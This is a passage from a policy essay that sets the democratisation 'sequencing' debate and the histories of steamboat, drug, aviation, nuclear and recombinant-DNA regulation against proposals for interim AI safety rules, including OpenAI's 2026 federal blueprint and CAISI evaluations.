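Carothers, who studies democracy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has a different objection to sequencing. Even if elections are risky in a weak state, he doubts that the people who govern before elections are held will make the state stronger.

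Carothers (2009) argues in *Rule of Law Temptations* that an autocrat may like having laws, because they help him control other people, but that the rule of law also requires judges he can't dismiss and officials who answer to the law before they answer to him. Both reduce his power, so he usually promises these reforms and then resists them. Carothers thinks an effective civil service also threatens him, since one with its own authority can refuse his orders. Wanting economic growth does little to change his mind, because an economy can grow for a long time without much progress towards the rule of law.

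The historical record mostly supports this. Carothers traces the chronic weakness of states and courts in almost all of Latin America to generations of authoritarian rulers, who often claimed to be strengthening both. He says the same of sub-Saharan Africa. A few autocrats did strengthen their states and courts, mainly in a small group of Asian countries. The sequencers can point to these successes, but a citizen who agrees to wait can't know in advance whether her ruler will do the same.

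Elected governments also neglect the rule of law. Carothers mentions corruption among new political elites, popular demands for harsh measures against crime, and Italy, which still has chronic problems after generations of democracy. But he claims that elected governments have no built-in reason to keep the courts weak. When power changes hands, the new government can break up the arrangements the old one profited from, and a free press can report abuses.

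He also thinks democracy often cannot be postponed. When Indonesia's authoritarian government collapsed in the late 1990s, citizens pushed for elections without asking whether the country met scholars' preconditions for democracy. He calls it largely a myth that Western countries built the rule of law first and added democracy later. In the nineteenth-century United States, frontier justice and slavery existed alongside competitive elections, and the country did not have tolerable versions of both the rule of law and democracy until the twentieth century.

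Sequencing also gives autocrats an excuse. Carothers reports that Chinese officials and Hosni Mubarak, then president of Egypt, often said that their countries needed a modern state and the rule of law before democracy. A ruler who says this can justify repression as preparation for democracy. He also controls the pace of that preparation and has a reason to delay it, because he loses power when it is finished.

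### Gradualism and postponement

Carothers accepts that a state needs a monopoly of force and a minimal ability to function before it tries open political competition, so he doesn't think every country should hold national elections immediately. But he objects to extending that requirement to capable, efficient and impartial institutions, which many democracies still lack.

Carothers's alternative is gradualism, in which a country introduces the core parts of democracy slowly but starts now. An authoritarian government might let independent newspapers and civic groups operate, or hold local elections. Where some political competition already exists, outsiders should help make it more meaningful. He thinks poverty, ethnic division and inexperience with political pluralism make success less likely but don't rule democracy out, and that reformers should plan for these obstacles. He says some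 countries should move quickly to free elections, while others show no sign of moving at all. He also warns that the United States has less influence over these choices than its experts tend to assume.

A ruler can describe almost any delay as gradual reform. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether each step gives people outside the government some new power to demand the next one. A presidential commission on the future of elections probably doesn't, but an independent newspaper does, because it can report what officials steal.

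Mansfield and Snyder's results are a problem for gradualism. They think partly democratic countries with weak institutions are the most dangerous, and a country that opens up in small steps may spend years in that condition. Taken at face value, their findings favour either moving quickly to full democracy or waiting. Carothers can reply that waiting under an autocrat rarely produces the institutions that would make a later move safe. Narang and Nelson have since given him a reason to doubt the findings.

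The two sides met in Washington in January 2007. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Debating the “Sequencing Fallacy”* (2007), Snyder stressed the high cost of failed democratisation and wanted the United States to give elections less priority. The debate continued in print in July, and *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (Carothers, 2007) summarises the exchange. Mansfield and Snyder repeated that rapid democratisation can lead to violence. Carothers answered that they had misdescribed his view and not addressed his main point, that authoritarian rule is at odds with building a democratic state.

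Francis Fukuyama took a position between them. He called consolidating a state a long and arduous process, and pointed to the tension between the violence rulers have used to build states and the liberal institutions people want afterwards. When he later published a history of political order, he told a meeting at the Carnegie Endowment that the state, the rule of law and accountable government are separate and need not develop together. China had a strong state early but never developed the rule of law. In Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Jewish societies, law based on religion came before the modern state. He added that holding elections is much easier than building a working judiciary. If he is right, quick reforms may often come first just because they are quick, whether or not there is a good argument for that order.

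Sheri Berman, a political scientist who studies European history, rejected the idea that democratisation must follow any particular sequence. She argued that today's successful democracies each took their own path, often a tumultuous one. This is a useful warning against copying one country's timetable, but it isn't a guide to what a government should do next.

### Counting the reforms

Since 2007 researchers have compared the order of reforms in hundreds of cases. Edgell, Boese and colleagues (2021), in *The Institutional Order of Liberalization*, studied 371 periods between 1900 and 2019 in which an autocracy became substantially freer. Of these, 145 led to democracy, 123 ended with the country sliding back, 87 ended in a stable regime that held elections but stayed authoritarian, and 16 came close to democracy but reverted to autocracy before the first election.

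They used 24 measures, such as whether opposition parties could operate and how common vote buying was, and compared them in pairs. If the score for parties was ahead of the score for vote buying in more than half of the observations, they counted parties as the earlier reform. For each reform, they then subtracted the number of reforms that came after it from the number that came before.

The order was much the same whether or not the country became a democracy. Voting rights and multiparty elections came early, while vote buying and the harassment of journalists ended late. The order in countries that became democracies accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the order in those that did not.

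The largest exception was the capacity of the body that runs elections. In the unsuccessful cases, 14 reforms came before it and none after, for a score of 14. In the successful cases, 5 came before and 3 after, for a score of 2. So countries that became democracies tended to have a competent election office earlier. This is the closest the debate comes to evidence about a regulator, since an election office also applies rules to powerful people who want to break them.

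This is still weak evidence. Edgell and colleagues describe a pattern and don't claim it is causal, and wealth might help a country both fund an election office and become a democracy. The gap was also much smaller in regimes that held elections but remained authoritarian. A ruler who expects to win may also want a competent election office, so competence without independence might not be enough.

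Morrison, Lundstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Chains in episodes of democratization*, object that this method averages over all the cases and can't show what happened in any one of them. They instead look for chains of improvement within each case. In Bahrain between 2000 and 2003, for example, the media became more critical of the government, then censorship eased, then civic groups gained more freedom. The attempt at democracy still failed.

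Morrison and colleagues applied this to 377 cases and 47 measures, this time including courts and legislatures. Freedom of association came first in 31 per cent of the chains, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance. Limits on the executive by judges and legislators tended to come late. Successful and failed cases again looked alike, and the researchers conclude that outside factors probably matter more than the order of reforms. The ten most common chains made up only 12 per cent of the total, which is consistent with Berman's view that countries take many different paths.

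Courts came late even in the successes, but this doesn't show that sequencing fails. Morrison and colleagues measure improvement from the year before each opening began, so a country that had already built excellent courts would show little improvement. Both studies also begin when an autocracy starts to open up, so they leave out the rulers who worry Carothers most, those who promise reform for decades and never start.

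Kuok (2008) compares only three countries, asking whether the experience of Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia supports Etzioni's claim that security prepares the ground for democracy. The article, which borrows Etzioni's title *Security First*, also notes difficulties in applying the principle. The three countries are a good test because each had decades of order under one dominant party or ruler, with different results. Singapore's governing party built a clean civil service and courts that foreign investors trust, while tightly restricting political competition. Indonesia had about thirty years of order under President Suharto, but its courts were corrupt at the end of his rule. Malaysia's results fell between the two.

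All three countries established order first, so that can't by itself explain the difference between them. Singapore is a small trading city whose rulers needed foreign companies to trust its judges, while in Indonesia Suharto's family and friends profited from untrustworthy judges. The three countries differ too much in size and wealth to prove anything, but comparing them gives us reason to ask what the people in charge stood to gain from a strong institution.

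### Who gains from a weak regulator?

This question applies to technology better than any of the proposed sequences does. Mansfield and Snyder write that powerful groups who feel threatened by democracy try to keep its institutions "weak and malleable". A manufacturer that feels threatened by inspectors can likewise try to keep a safety agency weak and malleable.

Suppose parliament has passed its ammonia act, and a competent regulator would make the manufacturer replace every seal early, at a cost of $40 million. This would spare 500,000 neighbours an average of $400 each in illness and lost work, or $200 million in total. But the company has a reason to spend up to $40 million on keeping the regulator small, while hardly anyone will campaign for months over $400, and most of the neighbours have never heard of the seal. Fukuyama makes the same point about corruption. In theory voters should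 punish it, but well-organised elites can get away with it because voters lack information and find it hard to act together.

The company may also find allies, as the German landowners did. The distance rule shuts out smallholders but not large farms, so the large farms have a reason to defend it even if it is stricter than necessary. They might support the company against inspectors if the company supports the distance rule in return. Legislators may accept this arrangement too, because they have already taken credit for acting and an agency would cost money every year.

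The floor could make this worse. If it prevents most of the early accidents, fewer voters will be angry, and the company can tell them that the law already regulates its machines. But without a floor, the company would oppose the regulator just as hard, and the neighbours would know even less. Companies' interests also differ, and a manufacturer that has already replaced its seals would benefit from a regulator that made its competitors replace theirs.

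The effect therefore depends partly on what the floor contains. Two acts could share the same four rules but differ in other ways. The first might keep the register of sites secret within a ministry and promise an agency "when appropriate". The second might publish the register, let neighbours sue over a leak that the owner hid, and pay for twenty staff to keep the records and visit sites. The two acts might prevent equally many accidents in the first year, but only the second gives people outside the government the means to ask for more. Its staff will also know something about seals by the time parliament debates a full agency. In Carothers's terms, the first act is postponement and the second is gradualism. The findings on election offices also slightly favour the second.

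Legislators should be particularly careful with a rule that takes effect only when an agency is ready, like the pre-release evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint. Waiting may be sensible, since an incompetent evaluation is of little use. But anyone who dislikes the evaluations can then prevent them by keeping CAISI underfunded, much as Mubarak could put off democracy by never finishing the state institutions that were supposed to come first. A fixed date and a guaranteed budget would make the evaluations harder to block.

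### Where the comparison breaks down

Carothers's autocrats can block the courts because nobody can remove them from office, but an ammonia company in a democracy can't cancel an election or arrest a judge. If it persuades the ministry to ignore a leak, the neighbours can still go to court, to a newspaper or to the opposition. A weak safety agency in a working democracy should therefore be easier to repair than a weak judiciary in a dictatorship, and the fourth premise is more plausible in such a country than the history of state-building alone would suggest. The two cases are much closer in a country without free elections or independent courts, where the ruler may own shares in the company and the neighbours are in the same position as the subjects of Shue's kindly dictator.

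Working courts and elections don't guarantee a good regulator, however. Voters weigh wages, taxes and many other issues when they choose a government, so the budget of a safety agency rarely decides an election. The changes of government that Carothers values can also harm an agency, because a new government may cut what the last one built. Indonesia created a strong anti-corruption commission in 2002, after its return to free elections, and the commission sent ministers and members of parliament to prison. In 2019 an elected parliament reduced the commission's independence.

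Speed also matters more in regulating technology than in building a state. A country suffers if its courts take two generations to become honest, but the courts are still useful once they do. If the ammonia regulator takes even five years to recover from a bad start, its inspectors will have hundreds of thousands of extra machines to check.

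## In what order were earlier technologies regulated?

The history of dangerous machines and medicines is a closer guide to what happens to a safety agency than elections and courts are. In the United States, steamboats, medicines, civil aviation, nuclear power and recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms) all eventually came under both binding rules and a capable regulator. The order varied, and some of these technologies killed many more people than others before both were in place.

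### Steamboats

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful American steamboat in 1807. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates that passengers and crew travelled a combined 50 million miles or so a year on the Mississippi and the other western rivers by 1825, and nearly 600 million by 1838.

Steamboat boilers often exploded, and for a long time nobody was sure why. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830 and killed some 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But only 500 copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

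In 1832, a House committee drafted a promising safety rule for boat boilers. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, reports that the committee doubted whether Congress knew enough to regulate how boats were built, but its bill required a hydrostatic test of every boiler every three months. In this test, an inspector fills the boiler with water and pumps it to a pressure well above what it will carry in use. A weak boiler leaks or cracks but doesn't explode, because water stores far less energy under pressure than steam does. The committee would not champion its own bill, and it did not become law.

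In two months of 1838, three steamboat disasters killed more than 300 people, according to Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*. That July, Congress passed an *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*.

The 1838 act is close to a pure test of the third premise, that existing bodies can enforce useful minimum standards, because it created no agency. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, paid the inspector $5 to certify that the boilers were "sound and fit for use", and took the certificate to a customs officer to get a licence. Running without a licence carried a $500 fine, half of which went to whoever reported the offence. A crew member whose negligence killed somebody could get ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. If a boiler burst and a victim sued, the court would presume that the owner or his crew had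 been negligent.

Hardly any of this worked. In 1848 Edmund Burke, the commissioner of patents, reported what customs officers and others had told him about the act. Mashaw summarises their complaints:

- The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors.
- The act set no standard for a sound boiler, and captains could pick the most lenient inspector along their route. Inspectors competed for the $5.
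- Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for simple negligence.
- The presumption of negligence drove some responsible owners out of business and left their trade to worse ones.
- The act made crews open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which in some conditions may have set off explosions.

Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people between 1839 and 1852, based on the yearly figures in Langlois and colleagues' paper. Deaths per mile travelled were falling both before and after the 1838 act, and the paper finds no measurable effect of the act.

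The act of 1852 was much stronger. It created nine supervising inspectors, chosen for their knowledge of steam and paid $1,500 a year, with local inspectors under them. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke their licences. They also had to test every boiler on a passenger boat hydrostatically once a year. Congress wrote the key numbers into the statute. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron a quarter of an inch thick, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch and had to withstand 165 in the test.

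People disagreed at first about whether the new law was working. In a letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, one of its backers claimed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The same magazine's *Steamboat Accidents* complained that a great many accidents had happened since the law took effect.

The backer was closer to the truth about the western rivers. Explosions there killed about 900 people in the five years up to 1852 and about 230 in the next five. (A newspaper that Mashaw quotes gave 1,571 and 315, but it may have counted other waters or other kinds of accident in the first figure.) Langlois and colleagues also estimate that from 1853 to 1860 the rate of explosions was on average about 60 per cent lower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

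The gap narrowed, though, from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling. Craftsmen had been improving pumps, gauges and boiler plates for decades, and the inspectors may partly have brought those improvements forward by a few years. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than the rules did. Deaths also rose again, to about 350 in the last three years of the decade.

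The supervising inspectors met as a board and dealt with problems that no statute could have covered in advance. They tested "fire-retardant" paint and found that it didn't work. They banned tin life preservers and one way of fitting the metal safety plugs that the statute required.

But the board had no chief, and a Treasury agent complained in 1855 that it was "a body with nine heads". In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 passengers, exploded with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prisons. As many as 1,800 died. Congress gave the service a central office in 1871. Even so, the *General Slocum* passed an inspection in 1904, a month before it caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died.

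### Medicines

Americans were buying factory-made medicines in great quantities long before Congress passed the first general federal law on them, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The act banned adulterated and falsely labelled medicines, but a company could still sell a poisonous one as long as the label was accurate.

In 1937 a chemist at a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a close relative of antifreeze. Nobody tested the mixture, even on animals. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead, while *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a total of 107. The FDA could seize the medicine only on the technicality that the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained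 alcohol.

Still, the FDA had inspectors, who recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had made. The agency had also been asking for a stronger law since 1933. It put together an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter nicknamed "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill nevertheless spent five years in Congress, according to FDA's *Part II*. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the arguments had been settled by 1937 and that Congress had stalled. After the deaths, Congress moved quickly, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new act on 25 June 1938.

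From then on, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes this as when the FDA began to change from a police force that confiscated bad drugs into a body that reviewed new ones. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing.

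This nearly happened with thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. In 1960 the American application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete. Each resubmission restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had given it to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials, which needed no approval.

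In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, even if the review ran late. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA got more control over trials. But safer defaults also make sick people wait longer for good drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 rules had more than halved the number of new medicines and brought patients little benefit, although his critics replied that the decline had started earlier.

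### Civil aviation

For two decades after the Wright brothers' flight of 1903, almost any American could buy an aeroplane and sell rides in it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 ended this and made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy, writing air traffic rules and investigating crashes.

American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than a million in 1938, so basic safety rules were in place before mass air travel, though flying had already killed many pilots and passengers. Much of the industry had asked for the law because reckless operators were scaring away passengers and insurers, and careful companies couldn't prevent that just by operating safely themselves.

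The department, however, was supposed to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and it investigated crashes on airways that it ran. In 1935 an airliner crashed in bad weather in Missouri, killing five people, including US Senator Bronson Cutting. The department put much of the blame on the airline. The airline blamed the department's radio beacon, and a Senate committee harshly criticized the department.

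Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Authority in 1938, with a separate Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. Two years later Roosevelt abolished the board and gave its work to a body that also wrote safety rules.

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying where no controller was responsible for keeping them apart. After two more collisions in 1958, between airliners and military jets, Congress set up the Federal Aviation Agency, with authority over both civil and military air traffic. The new National Transportation Safety Board took over accident investigation in 1967. In 1975 it became fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which by then housed the aviation regulator.

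### Nuclear power

Nuclear power began as a government monopoly. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The rules and the regulator were therefore both in place before the first large civilian plant started up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

The regulator was badly designed, because the 1954 act told the commission both to encourage the nuclear industry and to keep it safe. It had to decide whether to license the same companies it was trying to encourage. In 1957 Congress made private investment easier by limiting what the industry would have to pay after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that capping liability doesn't limit the harm itself.

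No recorded accident at an American nuclear power station has killed a member of the public. An experimental army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in 1961. The miners who dug uranium for the commission suffered the worst harm. Hundreds of them later died of lung cancer, and the commission had left mine safety largely to the states.

By the early 1970s, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own engineers doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and public hearings revealed that their superiors had not wanted to hear about it. Congress split the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975, when the country had about 50 reactors.

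After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old outlook of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. Others think the regulator then became too strict, since it licensed no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs and weak demand explain part of that gap. But utilities burned more coal than they would have with more reactors, and coal smoke kills people.

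### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy a gene taken from another species. Some of their colleagues worried that, for example, a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to observe a voluntary moratorium on the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

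About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that a few experiments should not be done. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and, for riskier work, required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

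A university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal funding, so in practice nearly everyone doing the research had to follow them. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would comply. Congress considered more than a dozen bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

The feared accidents didn't happen, and experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were even safer than scientists had hoped. The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. The first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, was approved in 1982. In 1986 the federal government divided oversight of such products among existing agencies, including the FDA.

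The clean record could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was little danger to begin with. If there was little danger, the precautions were a minor mistake that delayed most experiments by less than two years, and the most restricted ones by more.

### The dates side by side

| Technology | Wide use | First binding rule | Mature regulator | Harm in between | What the first rule lacked |
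| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steamboats | 1820s | 1838 | 1852 | About 1,560 deaths from explosions on the western rivers | A standard for boilers, and inspectors whom the owners did not pay |
| Medicines | Before 1906 | 1906 | 1962 | At least 105 deaths from one medicine; about 17 American babies harmed by another | Any check on safety before sale |
| Civil aviation | 1930s | 1926 | 1958 | 128 deaths in the 1956 collision alone | Independent accident investigators; one authority for all air traffic |
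| Nuclear power | Around 1970 | 1954 | 1975 | Three reactor operators; hundreds of uranium miners, many of whom died later | A regulator that did not also promote the industry |
| Recombinant DNA | Late 1970s | 1976 | 1986 | None known | Power over private companies |

The dates for mature regulators are debatable. A stricter historian might choose 1871 for steamboats and 1975 for aviation, and a more lenient one might choose 1938 for medicines. On the dates in the table, the regulator matured 10 to 56 years after the first binding rule, so a government that waited for a mature regulator would have delayed its first rule by that long. Most of these bodies did useful work well before they matured. Still, the invented calculation's allowance of 36 months to build a regulator looks optimistic compared with these cases.

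### Why some rules came before the disasters

Congress regulated steamboats and medicines only after many people had died, whereas binding rules for aviation, nuclear power and recombinant DNA came before widespread deployment.

For both steamboats and drugs, somebody had already written a better rule, but Congress didn't pass it until the public was angry, so the delay wasn't due to the lack of knowledge that Collingridge's dilemma suggests. The hydrostatic test was in a bill in 1832, six years before the first act and twenty years before the test became law. A new drug law was before Congress for four years before the elixir went on sale.

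For each technology that was given rules early, someone had a reason to want them and the power to get them. Aircraft makers and airlines lobbied for the 1926 act. The government owned all the nuclear technology and could set conditions for sharing it. One agency paid for most of the genetic research, and the scientists had warned of the risks. Nobody had similar power over hundreds of boat owners or the sellers of patent medicines.

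AI is somewhere in between. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and some of them say they want binding rules, as the airlines did. But these companies are private and compete with each other, some of their rivals are abroad, and no single funder can cut off their money.

### Whether early rules helped the later regulator

The 1838 act suggests that existing bodies cannot enforce every safety rule. It failed all four parts of the test for a rule that has to work without a specialist regulator: its standard was vague, judges could not check the inspectors, juries balked at the penalty, and Congress took fourteen years to fix it.

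The 1852 act still supports requiring a minimum set of clear physical tests, with a small paid staff to perform them, like the ammonia act that funds twenty inspectors. Langlois and colleagues credit the fall in explosions after 1852 especially to the hydrostatic tests. Congress could have required those tests in 1838 without a mature institution, because they needed only some competent people with pumps, paid independently of the owners.

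The record gives little sign that the weak act delayed the strong one, although nobody can know what would have happened without it. Langlois and colleagues say that people were dissatisfied with the weak act almost as soon as it passed. By 1844 steamboat engineers in Cincinnati were petitioning Congress for a licensing system, and Burke's report was in effect a list of fixes to the act. Western boat owners also wanted the inspections reformed, partly so that the government would pay for them.

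The other cases mostly support the same conclusion. The 1906 act left a gap that led to over a hundred deaths, but it also gave the country an agency that knew about the gap and campaigned to close it. Later aviation bodies kept the inspectors and certificates of 1926.

Nuclear power is the exception. For twenty years the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the industry, and it had reason to play down problems that would have strengthened the case for replacing it. But it was a full agency with a bad mandate, so its history is more of a warning about building the institution early than about passing a few rules early. Aviation had the same flaw in a milder form. Lawmakers can avoid it by not giving the job of promoting an industry to the people who enforce its minimum safety rules. The American AI centre's new name, which pairs "advancing innovation" with "standards",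 suggests that the US government has not fully learned this lesson.

Formal independence isn't enough either. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the people governing nuclear power in Japan habitually overlooked uncomfortable facts while following every procedure.

Recombinant DNA and steamboats also differ in who could change the rules. The NIH could loosen its own guidelines, and did so within three years. The steamboat board could fill in details but needed Congress to change its statute. Mashaw found that the board repeatedly requested amendments up to 1860, often with the support of the relevant committees, but Congress passed none of them. Minimum safety rules that only the legislature can revise may last much longer than anyone intended, whether they are too weak or too strict.

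### How much this says about AI

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. All five are famous American cases, and each ended with a regulator. People rarely write regulatory histories of technologies that never had a disaster or a regulator.

Other cases could make early rules look worse. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament aimed this interim rule at heavy steam engines but gave it no end date, and versions of it still applied when light motor cars appeared. Parliament did not lift the main restrictions until 1896.

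American cars, by contrast, had no general federal safety standards until the late 1960s, by which time road accidents had killed more than 1.5 million people. Yet Langlois and colleagues' comparison figures show that deaths per mile driven had already fallen by about 70 per cent since the mid-1920s. Wildavsky could fairly call this learning from mistakes, though a huge number of people died in the process.

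Differences in how fast technologies spread are a bigger obstacle to drawing conclusions about AI. Traffic on the western rivers grew about 3.4-fold in the fourteen years between the weak steamboat act and the strong one. At its recent pace, the computing power used to train AI models grows that much in about eleven months. Training computation, unlike river traffic, doesn't measure how much people use a technology, so AI may spread through the economy much more slowly than this. Even so, fourteen years would be a very long time to leave a weak AI law in force.

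Early safety rules can be useful even when a technology grows fast. The number of airline passengers doubled roughly every year and a half between 1926 and 1938, much faster than river traffic grew in any decade with good figures, and minimum safety rules were already in place when that growth began. Inspectors who start with a few hundred aircraft can learn the job before there are thousands.

AI may also cause a different kind of harm. A burst boiler killed the people near it, and other boats kept running while people argued about the cause. The FDA could send inspectors to retrieve 240 gallons of medicine, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a published model, and the disasters that worry Amodei would not be confined to one place. Learning from accidents worked tolerably well for steamboats because the country could recover from each disaster, even the *Sultana*.

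People also disagree about which comparisons are fair. Kierans and colleagues accept the criticism that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI, since governments control them centrally and they depend on scarce physical materials. They think civilian reactors are a better one, because reactors and AI are both useful and could both fail badly by accident. That seems reasonable for accidents but less so for copying, because an AI model, unlike a reactor, can be downloaded.

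The details of how particular rules failed probably apply to AI better than the timetables do. Inspectors who are paid by the companies they inspect have a reason to be lenient in any century, and an AI company hiring someone to test its model could choose its tester, as steamboat captains could choose their inspectors.

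## From interim rules to a working institution

Congress eventually replaced its weak early laws on steamboats, medicines and aviation with stronger ones, but it had not planned to, and people died while it hesitated. Lawmakers who deliberately adopt a safety floor can plan the handover to a mature institution at the same time. The fourth premise, that the floor doesn't stop the institution from maturing, depends partly on how well they plan that handover.

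The handover can fail in at least four ways. The interim rules may become permanent, or they may lapse before a replacement works. The new agency may lack the staff and methods to do what the law assumes it can do. Or the companies it regulates may supply so much of its expertise that they end up shaping its rules. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law is a good case because it describes how the United States would move from today's state laws to a new institution.

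### OpenAI's plan for the handover

The blueprint, which OpenAI published in June 2026, starts from three state laws on the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress would turn their common requirements into federal law, a process OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". It would also make CAISI permanent, with more money, better access to classified data and more freedom in hiring. Once CAISI was competent, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. "With this comprehensive federal framework in place", Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

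CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not approve or block its release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI gives several reasons for this design. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce and uses up money that small companies could better spend on safety. He also thinks that states lack the experts and classified systems to judge national security risks, and that people who defend computer networks need the best models quickly. According to the blueprint, evaluations should not discourage companies from releasing models in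 successive versions, and the system should draw on many experts rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI also wants CAISI to take on new duties only as it gets the staff and money to perform them.

These arguments are reasonable, and they also suit OpenAI, which would face one set of rules and no regulator able to stop a launch. Lehane hopes CAISI will help move AI safety towards preventing harm before it occurs, but an evaluator that can't block a release can do so only if the developer acts on its findings. Khan notes in her analysis of OpenAI's proposal that eight days later Anthropic proposed the opposite, a testing system modelled on aviation that would let the government block or reverse a release.

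Khan's main criticism is about timing. She thinks the blueprint's list of obligations is really a sequence with many of the early steps missing. Evaluations, audits and comparable safety reports all depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. If Congress passed the whole list now, only some of it would work immediately.

### When the interim rule never ends

In 1971 the new US Occupational Safety and Health Administration set limits on workers' exposure to hundreds of chemicals. Congress had given it two years to adopt existing standards without the usual hearings, so it took most of the limits from a list that industrial hygienists had drawn up in 1968. After that, every change needed fresh evidence and a long formal procedure. In 1989 the agency tried to update several hundred limits at once, but a court struck down the update in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit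 separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply.

Even with the original limits in place, the agency grew into a working institution with inspectors, scientists and legal powers. But it never managed to replace those limits. It had adopted them through a quick procedure but could change them only through a slow one, and companies that already met them had no reason to ask for stricter ones.

The early AI laws could last in the same way. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions, such as which companies its law covers and how officials sort incident reports, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of those decisions already looks doubtful. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic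 risk". The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened less than seven months after the law took effect, hurt nobody and did little damage, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report something similar.

A legislature can reduce this risk by making interim rules as easy to replace as they were to adopt. For example, it could let the agency use the quick procedure again once the agency has its own evidence, as long as it publishes that evidence and hears objections. Khan points out that open consultation also makes it harder for companies to influence a regulator quietly. Consultation would make the second round somewhat slower than the first, but the delay is probably justified.

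### When the floor disappears too soon

Khan worries most that Congress will preempt state law before the federal system works. Preemption takes one sentence in a statute, while evaluation methods take years to develop, so a Congress in a hurry may enact preemption long before the methods are ready.

OpenAI's wording delays preemption until the federal framework is "in place", but a legislator could say that a framework is in place on the day the president signs it, years before CAISI can evaluate anything. The scope is also unclear. Preemption covers laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects companies and states to spend years arguing in court about this phrase if Congress doesn't define it precisely.

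The invented figures used earlier (a monthly chance of disaster of 1 per cent without a floor and 0.4 per cent with one, over 36 months) give a rough idea of how much a gap could add to the risk. If Congress removed the floor after 12 months, the total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.996¹² × 0.99²⁴, or about 25 per cent. The chance would be 13 per cent if the floor lasted and 30 per cent if there had never been one, so the country would lose most of the benefit by removing it early.

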